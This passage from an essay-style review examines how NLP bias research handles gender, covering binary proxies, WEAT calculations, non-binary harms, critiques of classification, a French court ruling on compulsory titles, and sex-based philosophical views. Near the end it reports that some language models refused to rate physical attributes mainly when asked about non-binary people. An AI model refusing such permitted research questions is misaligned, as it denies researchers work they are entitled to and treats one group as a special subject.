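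Few papers stated outright that gender is immutable, but studies assume it when they look up people's gender in a database of first names, or when they collect a person's old posts and treat their gender as the same today.

The 92.8% figure describes NLP papers that mention gender, many of which were not about bias. Most of the papers outside coreference resolution dealt with either grammatical gender in languages other than English or guessing authors' gender from their writing. *Theories of “Gender” in NLP Bias Research* (Devinney, Björklund and Björklund, 2022) is a better source on bias research. It covers 176 papers on gender bias, read in two rounds. The first round covered 126 papers, collected in mid-2020 mainly from the bibliographies of earlier surveys, and 118 of them used a binary model. The second covered 50 papers chosen at random from the results of a search in September 2021.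 Of these, 41 used a binary model, which brings the total to 159 of 176, or about 90%. *Gender Trouble in Language Models* (Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher, 2025) gives the share as over 93% of all 176 papers, but that is the share for the first round alone.

The fall from 94% to 82% suggests some improvement, though the two rounds drew on different sources. Nine papers in the second round recognised more than two genders, but over half of them had trouble putting this into practice, for example because their data included few non-binary people. In both rounds, about half the papers never explained what they meant by gender.

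In *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem*, Ghosh and Wilson (2025) reviewed 189 papers on bias in AI systems from the previous ten years. They found that 155 gave no working definition of bias beyond a mathematical or technical one. Gender was by far the most common subject, appearing in 151 of the papers.

The audits may understate how much research looks beyond women and men. Hafner and colleagues note that research on people who are not cisgender usually appears under "anti-LGBTQ bias", so a search for "gender bias" can miss it. They object to this separation because the folk model also harms cisgender people. For example, a system that equates being a woman with being able to conceive misdescribes many cisgender women too.

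### How the methods leave people out

Researchers rarely set out to exclude anyone. The exclusion mostly comes with the choice of gender proxy. Devinney and colleagues counted the proxies in the papers they read, some of which used more than one:

| Proxy | First round (126 papers) | Second round (50 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Pronouns | 34 | 18 |
| Lists of gendered words | 31 | 15 |
| Pairs of gendered words | 26 | 9 |
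| First names | 21 | 8 |
| Labels from annotators | 12 | 6 |
| Grammatical gender | 6 | 4 |

A method built on word pairs needs every gendered word to have a counterpart that differs only in gender. Even words for women and men don't always pair up this way. For example, "spinster" is an insult, unlike "bachelor", which can also refer to a degree. "Non-binary" has no counterpart at all, so it can't help define a gender direction, and a program that swaps genders in training text has nothing to swap it with.

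Word lists can also exclude transgender men and women. Several papers reuse lists of words that are supposedly gendered by definition, including "uterus", "penis" and "ovarian cancer". Bolukbasi and colleagues accepted "she is to ovarian cancer as he is to prostate cancer" as an appropriate analogy. There is a case for keeping the analogy, because it holds for most patients and an embedding records tendencies. But calling the words gendered by definition is a stronger claim, because it implies that no man can have ovarian cancer, which is uncommon but possible.

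Researchers who infer gender from first names usually assign each name the gender of most people who have it. This puts every non-binary person in the wrong category. The method also depends on place and language, since "Jean" is typically a man's name in French and a woman's name in English. If researchers drop the names they are unsure of, they are left mostly with people from the cultural majority, for whom the records are best. Names are more defensible for comparing groups. For example, a researcher can compare how a system responds to names common among Black women and names common among white women. Devinney and colleagues consider pronouns one of the better proxies in English, especially when a study includes more than "he" and "she".

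Newer work takes its gender categories from older datasets. One team wrote that it assumed two genders "to be compatible with existing datasets", and that this "should not be understood as a rejection of non-binary gender". Devinney and colleagues answer that it is clearly a rejection. That seems unfair to what the team believed, but the study counts only two genders either way. Each study that uses the existing categories also gives later researchers another precedent to cite. *GKnow* (Veloso and Schütze, 2026) tests whether models can lose a stereotype without losing the meaning of words like "mother", and it treats first names as "factual gender". Veloso and Schütze acknowledge that this can be inaccurate and explain that they are following current NLP literature.

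Some researchers also exclude transgender people when they interpret results. Devinney and colleagues found three papers that dismissed sentences such as "he gave birth" as meaningless, nonsensical or biologically inaccurate. Such sentences are uncommon, but some transgender men do give birth. Anyone who balances training text by swapping genders and then discards the "impossible" sentences would lose true ones about these men. Some swaps do produce errors. Changing "she" to "he" in a sentence about Queen Elizabeth II misgenders a real person, but the same change is harmless for an invented character named Elizabeth, so a program would have to identify whom the sentence is about.

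### Why a two-sided test can't simply take a third word

Dev and colleagues measured how close occupation words were to "transman", "transwoman" and "nonbinary" in a word embedding, using the same four occupations as in the worked example of WEAT:

| Occupation | Cosine with "transman" | Cosine with "transwoman" | Cosine with "nonbinary" |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | −0.062 | −0.088 | 0.037 |
| engineer | −0.152 | −0.271 | −0.243 |
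| nurse | −0.095 | 0.050 | 0.129 |
| stylist | 0.018 | 0.062 | 0.015 |

For "man" and "woman", the values ranged from 0.382 to 0.809. Here most are close to zero, and the larger ones are negative.

With "man" in WEAT's attribute list $A$ and "woman" in $B$, there is nowhere to put "nonbinary". A researcher could put it in $B$ in place of "woman" and repeat the calculation:

| Occupation | Cosine with "man" minus cosine with "nonbinary" |
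|---|---|
| doctor | 0.772 |
| engineer | 0.794 |
| nurse | 0.487 |
| stylist | 0.367 |

With "doctor" and "engineer" as $X$ and "nurse" and "stylist" as $Y$, the average difference is 0.783 for $X$ and 0.427 for $Y$. Dividing the gap of 0.356 by the sample standard deviation of 0.211 gives an effect size of about 1.7. This is larger than the 1.5 for men and women and seems to show that nursing and styling are strongly stereotyped as non-binary jobs. The effect size is still about 1.3 with "woman" in $A$ instead of "man".

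Both numbers are misleading. All four occupations are much closer to "man" than to "nonbinary", by 0.605 on average. This gap is the most striking result in the data, but WEAT's score doesn't reflect it because the score is relative. The score measures only a contrast between weak associations, divided by a small standard deviation.

The low values probably come from a shortage of text. An embedding represents a word well only if the word appears often enough in the training text, and the nearest neighbours of "xe" in this one were fragments such as "xa" and "gtx". The "transman" column is evidence of a different problem, which is that the embedding fails people whom even a binary model of gender should cover. A transgender man is a man, so an embedding that had captured the word's meaning would relate "transman" to occupations roughly as it relates "man".

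Dev and colleagues also tried to widen the gender direction that Bolukbasi and colleagues had used for debiasing. They computed one direction from binary words, one from non-binary words such as "they" and "xe", and one from both sets together. The binary direction had a cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) of 1.48 from the combined direction, and the non-binary direction had a distance of 1.93. They concluded that the combined direction mainly follows binary gender. But the directions are principal components, whose signs are arbitrary, so two directions at a distance of 1.93 may lie on almost the same line and point opposite ways. On that reading, the combined direction follows non-binary gender more closely. Dev and colleagues also suspect that the combined direction separates common words from rare ones, which would make it useless for removing gender bias under either reading.

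Even with better data, occupations might not be the right thing to test. Stereotypes about women and men are often about work. Across a longer list of occupations, Dev and colleagues found average similarities between 0.46 and 0.50 for "man" and "woman" and close to zero for "nonbinary", which did not lean strongly towards stereotypically male or female jobs. A researcher who looked only at jobs might conclude that there were no stereotypes about nonbinary people.

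When Dev and colleagues tested pleasant and unpleasant words instead, they got a WEAT score of 0.916, with the binary words closer to the pleasant ones. In a set of adjectives, those nearest "man" included "good" and "great", while those nearest "transman" included "dishonest" and "careless". The rarity of the non-binary words could explain part of this too, because a poorly learned word can end up near almost any other word. "Genderfluid", for example, was near "montserratian". The non-binary list also contained "transgender", although many transgender people are men or women.

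The evidence from newer models is somewhat firmer. Hafner and colleagues gave 16 language models openings such as "The person who is nonbinary has" and measured the probability of 110 words for physical and mental illnesses. Most of the models associated words for transgender and gender-diverse people with mental illness. The researchers also measured how strongly the models linked gender words to bodily traits such as having testosterone. Some models consistently linked these traits more strongly to 47 unrelated nouns, used for comparison, than to words like "nonbinary" or "genderqueer". Comparing "he" and "she" across occupations would not have revealed either problem.

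### What non-binary respondents expected to go wrong

Dev and colleagues also surveyed 19 non-binary people who were familiar with AI. The respondents tried out three kinds of system and described harms that each could cause. They then rated the severity from 1 (no impact on people's lives) to 5 (significantly hinders them). One of the three tasks was named entity recognition, in which a program finds the names of people, places and organisations in a text. The table shows how many of those who answered chose 4 or 5:

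| Task | Representational harm | Allocational harm |
|---|---|---|
| Named entity recognition | 4 of 17 | 6 of 16 |
| Coreference resolution | 9 of 17 | 7 of 14 |
| Machine translation | 11 of 17 | 8 of 15 |

Some non-binary people choose names that are also ordinary nouns or consist of a single letter. Respondents found that the name recogniser did not identify "A Boyd" as a person, and they worried that a résumé scanner with the same weakness would reject an applicant for having no name. In a text about a player called Alice Smith, the coreference system took "they" to mean the soccer team instead of Smith. One respondent imagined lease software that filled in "he" or "she", so that a tenant who uses "they" would have to sign an incorrect document or go without the home.

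Translation worried respondents most. *Kathoey*, an accepted Thai word for some transgender people, can become "ladyboy" in English, which many would find insulting. A French sentence about a woman and her wife was translated as "she and his wife got married yesterday". This error affects cisgender lesbians just as much. A medical translation with masculine wording might lead a doctor not to ask a patient about pregnancy before prescribing a drug. Outside the three tasks, respondents mentioned grading software that marks neopronouns as mistakes and social media filters that remove LGBTQ posts but miss abuse aimed at non-binary people.

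The survey is useful as a list of things to test, but it gives little evidence of how common the harms are. The question asked respondents to think of a bad outcome, so it is unsurprising that at least 16 of the 19 could see or think of one for each task. Some errors occurred in the demonstrations, but the lost jobs and homes were hypothetical. The sample was also narrow. All but two respondents were white, none were Black, Indigenous or Latinx, and most lived in the United States, with most of the others from Canada or western Europe. Dev and colleagues acknowledge these limits and describe the survey mainly as a trial of its design.

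### The case for staying with two genders

Researchers who test only women and men usually defend the choice as practical, and rarely claim that other people don't matter. Their most common reason is a lack of data. One team that Devinney and colleagues quote relied on "she" and "he" to find women and men in text, could not easily add singular "they", and found too few examples of "ze". The difficulty is real, since two other teams that did add singular "they" to their experiments could not analyse the results in the same way, partly because the models tended to treat it as plural.

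Critics reply that researchers can look for text elsewhere. Devinney and colleagues had this problem in their earlier work on news articles, where the category meant for people who were neither men nor women filled up with mixed groups of men and women. They noticed early and collected a second set of texts with enough non-binary people in it. Cao and Daumé III assembled 95 documents from Wikipedia, LGBTQ periodicals and fan fiction, in which 35% of the pronouns were "they" and 18% were neopronouns. But Dev and colleagues found that another possible source, the Non-Binary Wiki, consists mostly of short biographies and leans towards Western cultures. Specialised collections are good enough for finding failures, but a score on them is a poor estimate of how a system performs on ordinary text.

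Dev and colleagues also argue that the shortage of data is part of the harm. They propose a cycle in which systems trained on text that rarely mentions non-binary people produce more such text, which people then read, imitate and use to train new systems. This is plausible, but they do not measure it.

Some studies have a stronger reason to count only two genders, because they rely on official statistics. In *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) asked versions of one language model to write stories about workers in 15 occupations. In half of the experiment, the prompt left out the worker's gender, and they compared the genders in the resulting stories with US labour statistics. Those statistics count only women and men, so the comparison can't include anyone else. Other countries' data can be more detailed. Carpenter, Feir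 and colleagues, for example, were able to study the earnings of non-binary people in Canada.

The labour statistics don't explain why the other half of the experiment, where the prompt stated the worker's gender, included only men and women. The researchers compared these stories for variety, sentiment and how favourably they portrayed the worker, and could have included non-binary workers by adding 30 profiles to the existing 60. In the half without a stated gender, a program labelled each main character "male", "female" or "none". A story about someone called "they" would most likely get "none", and the researchers left those stories out when they calculated the odds that the model would write about a woman.

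The argument from small groups has a similar limit, because it applies only to studies of real users, where a company may have too few non-binary customers to measure a modest gap in error rates. Researchers who write their own test sentences can write as many as they need. Large gaps also take fewer examples to detect. By the usual conventions, about a dozen examples of each pronoun would be enough to detect the gap between "he" and "they" that Rudinger and colleagues found in the neural system they tested. Critics can also argue that if nobody should be treated worse because of their gender, as the fairness view holds, it makes no difference how many people share that gender.

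The most general defence is that research has to start somewhere. Women are about half the population, the evidence of bias against them is extensive, and a method that can't handle two groups will not handle five. This is a good reason to start with two genders but a less convincing reason to continue with only two, partly because the early choices became obstacles. Gender directions, word pairs and two-category datasets don't extend easily to more genders, and later researchers kept using them because earlier ones had. Devinney and colleagues point to a survey that recommended studying non-binary genders in future while defining gender bias as a preference for "one gender over the other", a definition that excludes them.

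Critics don't reject every study that covers only women and men. Devinney and colleagues praise one paper that explains exactly why it is limited to two genders and repeatedly considers whom this leaves out. They object more to vague appeals to "technical limitations", which suggest that nobody tried. The two sides are therefore closer than they appear. A paper can legitimately report a gap between women and men, as long as it doesn't present a small gap as proof that a system is fair to everyone.

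### Have recent papers changed?

Recent papers acknowledge the problem more often than they change their methods. Devinney and colleagues found that about a fifth of the papers in their first round, and about a third in the second, acknowledged that gender is not binary but used two categories anyway. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 do the same:

- *Exploring Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2025), a study of German, uses two genders "due to current methodological constraints" and concedes that this contributes to the exclusion of non-binary people.
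- *Exploring Gender Bias Beyond Occupational Titles* (2025) moves away from jobs, as some critics would like, but still treats gender as strictly binary and admits that this oversimplifies.
- Veloso and Schütze write that most related work is binary and that their models rarely predict gender-neutral pronouns. They accept that their choice contributes to the erasure of non-binary identities.
- Gadhia and colleagues name the labour statistics as their reason and call for occupational tests that do not depend on binary census categories.

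The rarity of neutral pronouns in model output is a weak justification, because it is just what critics want researchers to measure. Veloso and Schütze partly did this by recording how often a model preferred a neutral word, "they" or "person", to a masculine or feminine one. On stereotyped prompts, one model never preferred the neutral word at first, but did so 30% of the time after they switched off 50 of its artificial neurons. They grouped these answers under "other", so the results provide some evidence about neutral wording but none about non-binary people.

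Some newer work tests for more than two genders. Hafner and colleagues built their tests around a wider set of gender terms from the start, and *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) proposes a framework for evaluating how language models handle gender diversity, on the grounds that existing frameworks remain binary. The simplest way to widen a test is to add a third category, but respondents in the survey by Dev and colleagues also objected to that. "Non-binary" covers people with no gender, people with more than one and people whose gender changes over time, and a single category doesn't distinguish between them.

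## The objection to classifying people and words by gender

Some critics object to classifying people and words by gender at all, because they believe that classification helps create the differences it appears to record. They think that adding categories beyond male and female would fix very little. Several draw on queer studies, an academic field that examines how societies come to treat some genders and sexualities as normal and others as deviant.

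### Gender as something people do

Much of the objection rests on Judith Butler's theory that gender is "performative". On this theory, as Calado (2025) summarises it in *Some Myths About Bias*, people make gender real by acting out gender roles, and it is neither an inner truth nor a biological fact. This reverses the everyday view that people act in feminine or masculine ways because of a gender they already have.

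Butler uses "performative" to mean that people enact gender within constraints, not that they choose it as an actor chooses a part. Larson (2017), in *Gender as a Variable in Natural-Language Processing*, explains that these performances both follow existing norms and reinforce them. A clerk who addresses a letter to "Mrs Smith", for example, follows a convention and makes it seem a little more natural. Butler adds that the norms regulate people, since anyone who fits neither of two opposed categories becomes hard to recognise at all.

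If Butler is right, a program that guesses an author's gender has no fixed attribute to detect. It can only compare the writing with conventions about how women and men write, and its guesses then help to maintain those conventions. Larson quotes Bamman, Eisenstein and Schnoebelen, who studied Twitter users in 2014 and warned that research which starts from two categories becomes a "house of mirrors", able to find evidence only for those two. In a 2010 Twitter study, for example, researchers found about 500 women and 500 men by starting from sources such as sororities, fraternities and hygiene products for each sex. They then trained a program to predict gender from what these users wrote. The program may have learned how fraternity and sorority circles differ, which is poor evidence about everyone else. When Bamman and colleagues grouped users by their language, they found patterns that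 did not follow the division between women and men.

Gender can have effects even if the theory is right that conventions produce it. Those conventions can also produce pay gaps, and an employer can keep treating women worse after a developer stops recording people's gender.

### Calado's two myths

Calado applies these ideas to word embeddings, especially to WEAT and the debiasing method of Bolukbasi and colleagues. Calado argues that researchers tend to think in opposed pairs of every kind, not just "woman" and "man", and that this habit leads to two "myths" about bias.

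The first myth is that bias is categorical, meaning that a test can find it present or absent and express it as one score. Following an earlier survey, Calado distinguishes three kinds of bias. A stereotype is a prejudice about a group, denigration is derogatory language such as slurs, and underrepresentation is a relative lack of information about a group. These need different remedies. For example, more text about a group might correct underrepresentation but wouldn't address slurs.

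Calado gives the example of a 2021 study which found that common first names had more positive associations than rare ones, which often belonged to minorities. A single score would suggest hostility towards the minority, although part of the cause is that the names are rare. The misleading effect size calculated earlier for "nonbinary" is a similar case.

WEAT gives a graded number, so "categorical" isn't quite the right word for it. Researchers can also test separately for stereotypes with occupation words, for denigration with unpleasant words and for underrepresentation with word counts. They could keep measuring, but they would have to check the results against one another, as the rare names show.

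The second myth is that bias is zero-sum, meaning that women and men are mirror images and equality requires giving both the same associations. Calado replies that gendered words are not symmetrical and that some stereotypes describe people without limiting them. "Delicate", which embeddings associate with women, can mean subtle or sensitive as well as weak. Calado argues that the harm comes from a further step, such as concluding that women need protection and control because they are weak. Removing the association would therefore remove harmless meanings too. But Calado gives no test for telling harmless associations from harmful ones, and Bolukbasi and colleagues argued that even flattering associations can lead to discrimination.

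Calado would keep the binary but use it differently, by multiplying and mixing gendered expressions. Calado suggests, for example, adding phrases like "the pretty doctor" to training text. The evidence for this is thin, since most of Google Translate's errors remained when Stanovsky and colleagues added such adjectives to their test sentences. Calado also leaves non-binary identities to future work, so the proposals don't go as far as the theory behind them.

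### Antidiscrimination law as a model

*Where fairness fails* (Hoffmann, 2019) traces three weaknesses of fairness research to the idea of discrimination that the research shares with American law.

Hoffmann first criticises the search for a culprit, following the legal scholar Alan Freeman. Freeman argued in 1978 that US courts expected victims to trace their injury to a particular wrongdoer, so the law could not address wider social conditions. Engineers who no longer blame a prejudiced programmer often blame bad data or a bad algorithm instead. Hoffmann also criticises talk of biases that "sneak in" to systems, because it makes them sound like accidents when institutions actively maintain them.

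Courts also considered one kind of disadvantage at a time. Kimberlé Crenshaw, the legal scholar known for the idea of intersectionality, found that Black women lost employment cases partly for this reason. Judges looked at the treatment of Black men to test for race discrimination and of white women to test for sex discrimination, and neither test could reveal treatment that only Black women received. A WinoBias score has the same limit, since it covers only gender. Hoffmann doesn't think testing more combinations of groups is enough, because such tests still take the groups as given and show who is worse off but not how institutions came to favour everyone else.

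Hoffmann's third complaint is that fairness research concentrates on rights, opportunities and resources. Equal error rates can have unequal consequences, because a wealthier person has more time and money to contest a wrong decision. Some harms have little to do with distribution. Hoffmann cites the degrading results that Google once returned for the search "black girls", and argues that compensation does not repair an attack on someone's dignity.

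In *Terms of Inclusion*, Hoffmann extends the criticism to inclusion itself, arguing that it can help hide problems intrinsic to technologies of surveillance and social sorting. By this argument, a marketing database that adds a third gender option is still a tool for sorting people.

Crenshaw's example also supports the other side. The courts failed Black women by refusing to treat them as a group, so these women needed an additional category, at least for making comparisons. Hoffmann, who discusses only the United States, says the three limits are not absolute and does not rule out rights and resources as part of a solution.

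### Guessing gender from names and writing

Software that guesses people's gender is a practical test of the objection, because it classifies people whom nobody has asked. Larson proposes four guidelines for researchers:

1. Explain what theory of gender the research question assumes.
2. Use gender as a variable only if the question requires it.
3. Explain how people or texts received their gender labels.
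4. Respect the difficulty that some people have when a form asks for their gender.

Larson considers people's own answers the "gold standard" but shows that researchers may still have to group them. In an earlier study, Larson asked participants for their gender in an open text box and received eight different labels. Larson grouped "F", "Fem", "Female" and "female" as "Gender F", and "Cis Male", "M", "Male" and "Masculine" as "Gender M". Larson admits that the resulting categories were still binary, but readers could see how the labels had been grouped and criticise the decision.

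Keyes goes further and advises designers not to build gender recognition at all. Keyes argues that training face recognition software on more photographs of transgender people would not be enough, because the software would still need a list of categories, and no list could cover every non-binary gender. Keyes's deeper reason is that transgender people know their own gender despite the gender others have assigned them. Keyes therefore calls a "trans-inclusive" system that assigns gender without consent "a contradiction in terms".

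The errors are also more common for some groups than for others. The University of Colorado's *Facial recognition software has gender problem* (2019) describes a test in which commercial services misidentified transgender men up to 38% of the time and non-binary people every time. Keyes points to proposals for systems that would alert staff when someone of the "wrong" gender enters a bathroom, and a mistake by such a system could lead to a confrontation with the police.

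Keyes's argument is in some tension with Butler's. If gender is not an inner truth, as Butler argues, it is unclear what people know when they know their own gender. A defender of Keyes could answer that people's own accounts of their gender deserve priority out of respect, whatever gender turns out to be. That answer would be enough to support Keyes's conclusion, and it applies to classifying people by their names or writing as much as by their faces.

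Genderify, a marketing service launched in 2020, guessed gender from a name, username or email address. The Verge's *Service that uses AI to identify gender based on names* (2020) reports that it rated "Meghan Smith" 60.4% likely to be female but "Dr. Meghan Smith" 75.9% likely to be male. Even "Mrs Joan smith" scored 94.1% male. Synced (2020) recorded scores of 98.4% male for "professor" and 61.7% female for "stupid". The company closed the service soon after launch because of the public outcry.

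A better program could avoid the stereotype about doctors, but it would still label every customer male or female. *Comparison and benchmark of name-to-gender inference services* describes more careful services as tempting for large studies because they are accurate, though many rely on closed data that researchers can't check.

Companies often have alternatives to classifying people by gender. Keyes suggests that designers first ask whether a product needs gender at all, and then whether they could measure what they are using gender to estimate. For example, an advertiser can use a customer's interests instead of gender. Google dropped gender labels from its image analysis service in 2020 on the grounds that a person's gender cannot be inferred from appearance, according to Biometric Update's *Google responds to limitations of gender labels in facial analysis*.

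### The ruling on compulsory titles

European privacy law has led to a rule much like Larson's second guideline. The French company SNCF Connect required people buying train tickets online to choose "Monsieur" or "Madame". Mousse, an LGBTI rights association, complained to the French data protection authority, which rejected the complaint in 2021. Mousse went to court, and the French judges referred the case (C-394/23) to the EU's highest court, which ruled on 9 January 2025.

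The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, limits companies to the personal data they need for their purposes. In *GDPR and rail transport* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union describes two possible justifications for a railway company collecting customers' titles. The court rejected the first, that the company needed titles to carry out its contract with the customer, because a railway can write to its customers with generic, inclusive greetings.

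The second justification was the company's legitimate interest in personalised messages. The court held that this justification fails if the company did not tell customers about the interest when it collected the data, if it processes more data than is strictly necessary, or if customers' rights outweigh the interest. It said their rights might outweigh the interest in particular because of the risk of discrimination on grounds of gender identity.

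France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, applied the ruling on 31 July 2025. ILGA-Europe's *French Court orders end to mandatory gender titles on train tickets* notes that the form had offered no neutral title. The court's *SNCF Connect must make the collection of titles optional and not mandatory* explains that the company may ask for a title but may not require one. Some night trains have sleeping compartments reserved for women travelling alone, which require information about gender to book, but the judges did not accept that this justified demanding a title from every passenger.

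Both courts asked whether the company needed gender data for its purpose, and found that it did not need them to greet customers politely. Neither court banned gender data, and the case did not address whether a company may use them for the different purpose of checking whether its software treats customers equally.

### Whether a description can leave gender out

A system that doesn't guess gender needs another way to describe people. The researchers who tested the face services recommended labels such as "long hair" or "make-up". *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (Wan, Lin and Kreiss, 2026) tested whether readers take such descriptions as neutral.

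The researchers collected 316 physical attributes, of which 170 came from language models, 96 from six novels and 50 from people who wrote descriptions for the study. They then asked 304 people in the United States to rate, from 1 to 7, how likely someone would be to say that a woman, a man or a non-binary person has a given attribute. Each participant rated an attribute for only one of the three genders, which discouraged direct comparisons. The study gathered 14,706 ratings.

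Participants associated 53% of the attributes significantly more strongly with one gender than with the others. Chance explains little of this, since at the usual 5% significance threshold it would produce only about 16 such results among 316 attributes. Participants agreed most in their ratings for women and least in those for non-binary people. They seldom gave non-binary people the highest rating.

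However, the 53% depends on the mix of phrases, so it is a poor estimate for descriptive language in general. Among the attributes people wrote for the study, high ratings for women tended to go with low ratings for men (correlation −0.61). Among those from novels, the two ratings tended to rise together (0.27).

Wan and colleagues put the same question to 16 language models. Claude Opus 4.6 came closest to the human ratings, with an average correlation of 0.669, and GPT-OSS-20B was furthest away at 0.173. Some models declined to answer, far more often when the question was about non-binary people. One typical refusal was that non-binary people can have any eye shape. This is equally true of women and men, so a model that objects only when asked about non-binary people is treating them as a special subject. Nearly all the refusals came from Gemini 3 Flash and from open models trained to follow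 instructions. The versions of those open models without that training rarely refused, so the training is a likely cause.

These results weaken the claim that omitting "he" and "she" removes gender from a description. The practice can still achieve its main purpose of avoiding unsupported claims about a person's gender. The caption "a person with long hair" may lead readers to picture a woman, but it remains true if the person is a man. Participants also saw each phrase without context, and their ratings may partly reflect how common an attribute is.

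### Finding discrimination without categories

Anyone looking for gender discrimination needs gender categories, just as Wan and colleagues needed them to discover that supposedly neutral words are not neutral. Suppose a company's software screens 500 women and 500 men for a job, and invites 100 of the women and 150 of the men. If the company knows the applicants' gender, it can see that the software invited 20% of the women and 30% of the men. Otherwise it knows only that the software invited 250 of 1,000 applicants. Removing gender from the applications wouldn't make the software fair, since it could still react to first names or career breaks.

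A reviewer raised this problem with Larson, who agreed that researchers need gender as a category when they check a system for bias. Companies face the same conflict. Partnership on AI's *Fairer algorithmic decision making and its consequences* reports that most legal and policy teams advise against collecting sensitive demographic data unless the law requires it. Privacy therefore often takes precedence over checking whether a product is fair.

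Researchers can avoid classifying people by classifying words instead. Test sentences with "he", "she", "they" and "xe" can expose many failures without requiring anyone to disclose their gender. These tests are less useful for showing how a system treats its actual users, whose names, writing and circumstances vary in ways that no test writer can fully anticipate.

Larson and Keyes both prefer self-reported gender, which avoids having software decide what someone is. Its main weakness is that some people don't answer. Suppose a chatbot misgenders 40 of a company's 100 non-binary customers. Half of those 40 lose trust and decline to state their gender, while everyone else answers. The company would then find 20 errors among 80 people and report an error rate of 25% instead of 40%. Making the question compulsory would bring back the problem that Mousse complained about. For social media research,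 Keyes suggests looking in people's profiles for pronouns or for words like "enby", an informal term for a non-binary person. This respects how people describe themselves, although they didn't write their profiles for research.

For some questions, self-reported gender is also the wrong thing to measure. In Larson's example, a researcher studying whether a teacher treats pupils differently by gender may need to know which gender the teacher takes each pupil to be. The same applies to software that reacts to names. If a recruiting program marks down applicants called Meghan, it does so whether a particular Meghan is a woman, a man or non-binary. An auditor can sort names by the gender they suggest without claiming to know anyone's actual gender.

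When an audit does need data about real people, the most defensible compromise is to collect gender only for the audit. Disclosure is voluntary, and the company stores the answers apart from its other records and publishes results only for groups. This meets Keyes's main complaint, because no system assigns a gender to anyone or acts on it. A leak could still expose people who have told few others that they are transgender. The compromise would not satisfy Hoffmann, because the audit still compares fixed groups and doesn't address whether the company should be sorting people in this way. But neither Hoffmann nor Calado offers a way to find the gap between 20% and 30% in the hiring example without using categories.

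## The objection to building language systems around gender identity

Larson and Keyes, who distrust software that guesses gender, both defer to what people say about themselves. Most proposals for inclusive language technology do the same. If Alex identifies as a woman and goes by "she", a system should follow suit. Another group of critics objects to this rule. They make three claims, which people often run together:

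- "Woman" and "man" name sexes, so a system that applies them by gender identity gets the facts wrong.
- People disagree about what these words mean, and a system that serves everyone should not take a side.
- Nobody has a duty to use the pronouns that someone else has chosen.

A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the others. The claim about facts even conflicts with the claim about neutrality, because someone who thinks it is a fact that women are adult females will want a chatbot to state it as one.

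### "Woman" as a word for a sex

Byrne (2020), a philosopher at MIT, argues in *Are women adult human females?* that someone is a woman if and only if that person is an adult human female. The claim covers possible people as well as actual ones, but it doesn't imply that "woman" and "adult human female" are synonyms. Byrne would be satisfied if the claim were very nearly true, as long as "woman" is a biological category like "mammal" and not a social one like "firefighter". Almost all philosophers who have considered the question disagree.

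Byrne gives six arguments and thinks that one about animals may be the most compelling. English has single words for the adult females of many species, such as "doe", "mare" and "hen", because hunters and farmers needed them. Byrne argues that it would be surprising if English had no such word for humans, and that "woman" is the only candidate. Someone might reply that people classify one another by social role instead. Byrne answers that a category can be socially important and still be biological, as "peacock" is despite the bird's importance in Hindu mythology.

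Other arguments rest on particular cases. Mitochondrial Eve, the most recent ancestor all living humans share through the female line, lived more than 100,000 years ago. Nobody knows what role she had or how she saw herself, yet geneticists call her a woman. In a French short film from 2010, men push strollers and women harass them in the street, but viewers still see the men as men in women's roles. The writer Norah Vincent lived as a man to research a book but remained a woman throughout.

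These cases support the view that social role doesn't make someone a woman, but they are much weaker evidence about gender identity. Animals have no beliefs about their gender, and Vincent was working undercover. Byrne does imagine Vincent becoming convinced for a few months that the performance had made her a man, and says she would have been wrong. But a brief mistake about a theory is a poor substitute for a transgender person's lasting sense of who they are.

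The usual counterargument is that transgender women are women, that they are not female, and that "woman" therefore can't mean an adult female. Byrne objects that philosophers treat the first premise as obvious when many people, including some feminists and some transgender women, reject it. If transgender women's testimony supports the first premise, it also undermines the second, because some of them say they are female. This is a fair criticism of how philosophers have argued, but it doesn't show the first premise is false.

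Intersex conditions raise a different problem. Byrne imagines someone who has no sex chromosomes, ovaries or testes but looks female from birth. This person seems to be a woman without being female. One reply is that if her body makes her a woman, the category is still biological, only slightly more complicated. Another is that being a woman differs from rightly being treated as one, and that it would be pedantic to keep this person out of a women-only space, whatever the correct definition is.

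Byrne's article drew several replies. In *Escaping the Natural Attitude About Gender* (2020), Dembroff disputes its assumptions and method and points out that "women are adult human females" is a slogan of anti-trans activists. In *Gender Muddle* (2021), Byrne rejects the charge that the article was an unscholarly attempt to defend the slogan. In *Deflating Byrne's "Are Women Adult Human Females?"* (2021), Heartsilver argues that the article gives no reason to doubt that transgender women are women. In *Women Are Not Adult Human Females*, Mason rejects the thesis both as a claim about which people are women and as a definition.

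Doubts about gender identity also come from people who don't want to define women by sex. Many philosophers think a theory that includes transgender people needs a substantial account of gender identity as something internal. Hernandez and Bell (2025) question the motivation for such an account in *Much Ado About Nothing*.

### Whether "she" conveys sex

Byrne (2023), in *Pronoun Problems*, extends the sex-based view to pronouns. "She is in the field" needs correcting if the animal in the field is a stallion rather than a mare, and the same seems to go for people. Even a denial such as "It is false that she is in the field" still conveys that the animal or person is female, much as "Dr. Ampleforth isn't at the door" still conveys that Ampleforth is a doctor. Linguists disagree about whether to call this a presupposition or a conventional implicature, but on either account the speaker takes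 the information for granted instead of asserting it.

Byrne therefore distinguishes "linguistically correct" pronouns, which match a person's sex, from "courtesy" pronouns, which match the sex that the person lives as. The main example is Tom, a transgender man with a beard and a deep voice whose colleagues all call him "he". Calling Tom "she" at work would be cruel and would invade his privacy. But in Byrne's view, two close friends who know Tom's history do him no wrong if they say "she" while talking privately about how testosterone might affect his health.

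The objection's weak point is its assumption about current English. Many people call transgender women "she" without feeling that they are making an exception. Byrne leaves a full study of language change for another paper, but notes that people who refuse to call a transgender athlete "she" are competent speakers who feel that something is wrong with the word. That is true, but people who do call the same athlete "she" are competent speakers too. The evidence suggests that usage is divided, and if so, grammar alone can't show that either group is mistaken.

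### The case against misgendering

In *Misgendering and Its Moral Contestability*, Kapusta (2016) argues that linguistic competence is the wrong test. Kapusta uses "misgendering" broadly, to include definitions of "woman" that exclude transgender women or rank them as lesser members. The central example is Laura, a fictional transgender woman of about 55. Her doctors have advised against surgery because of her diabetes and high blood pressure, hormones have changed her appearance very little, and most people who meet her take her for a man.

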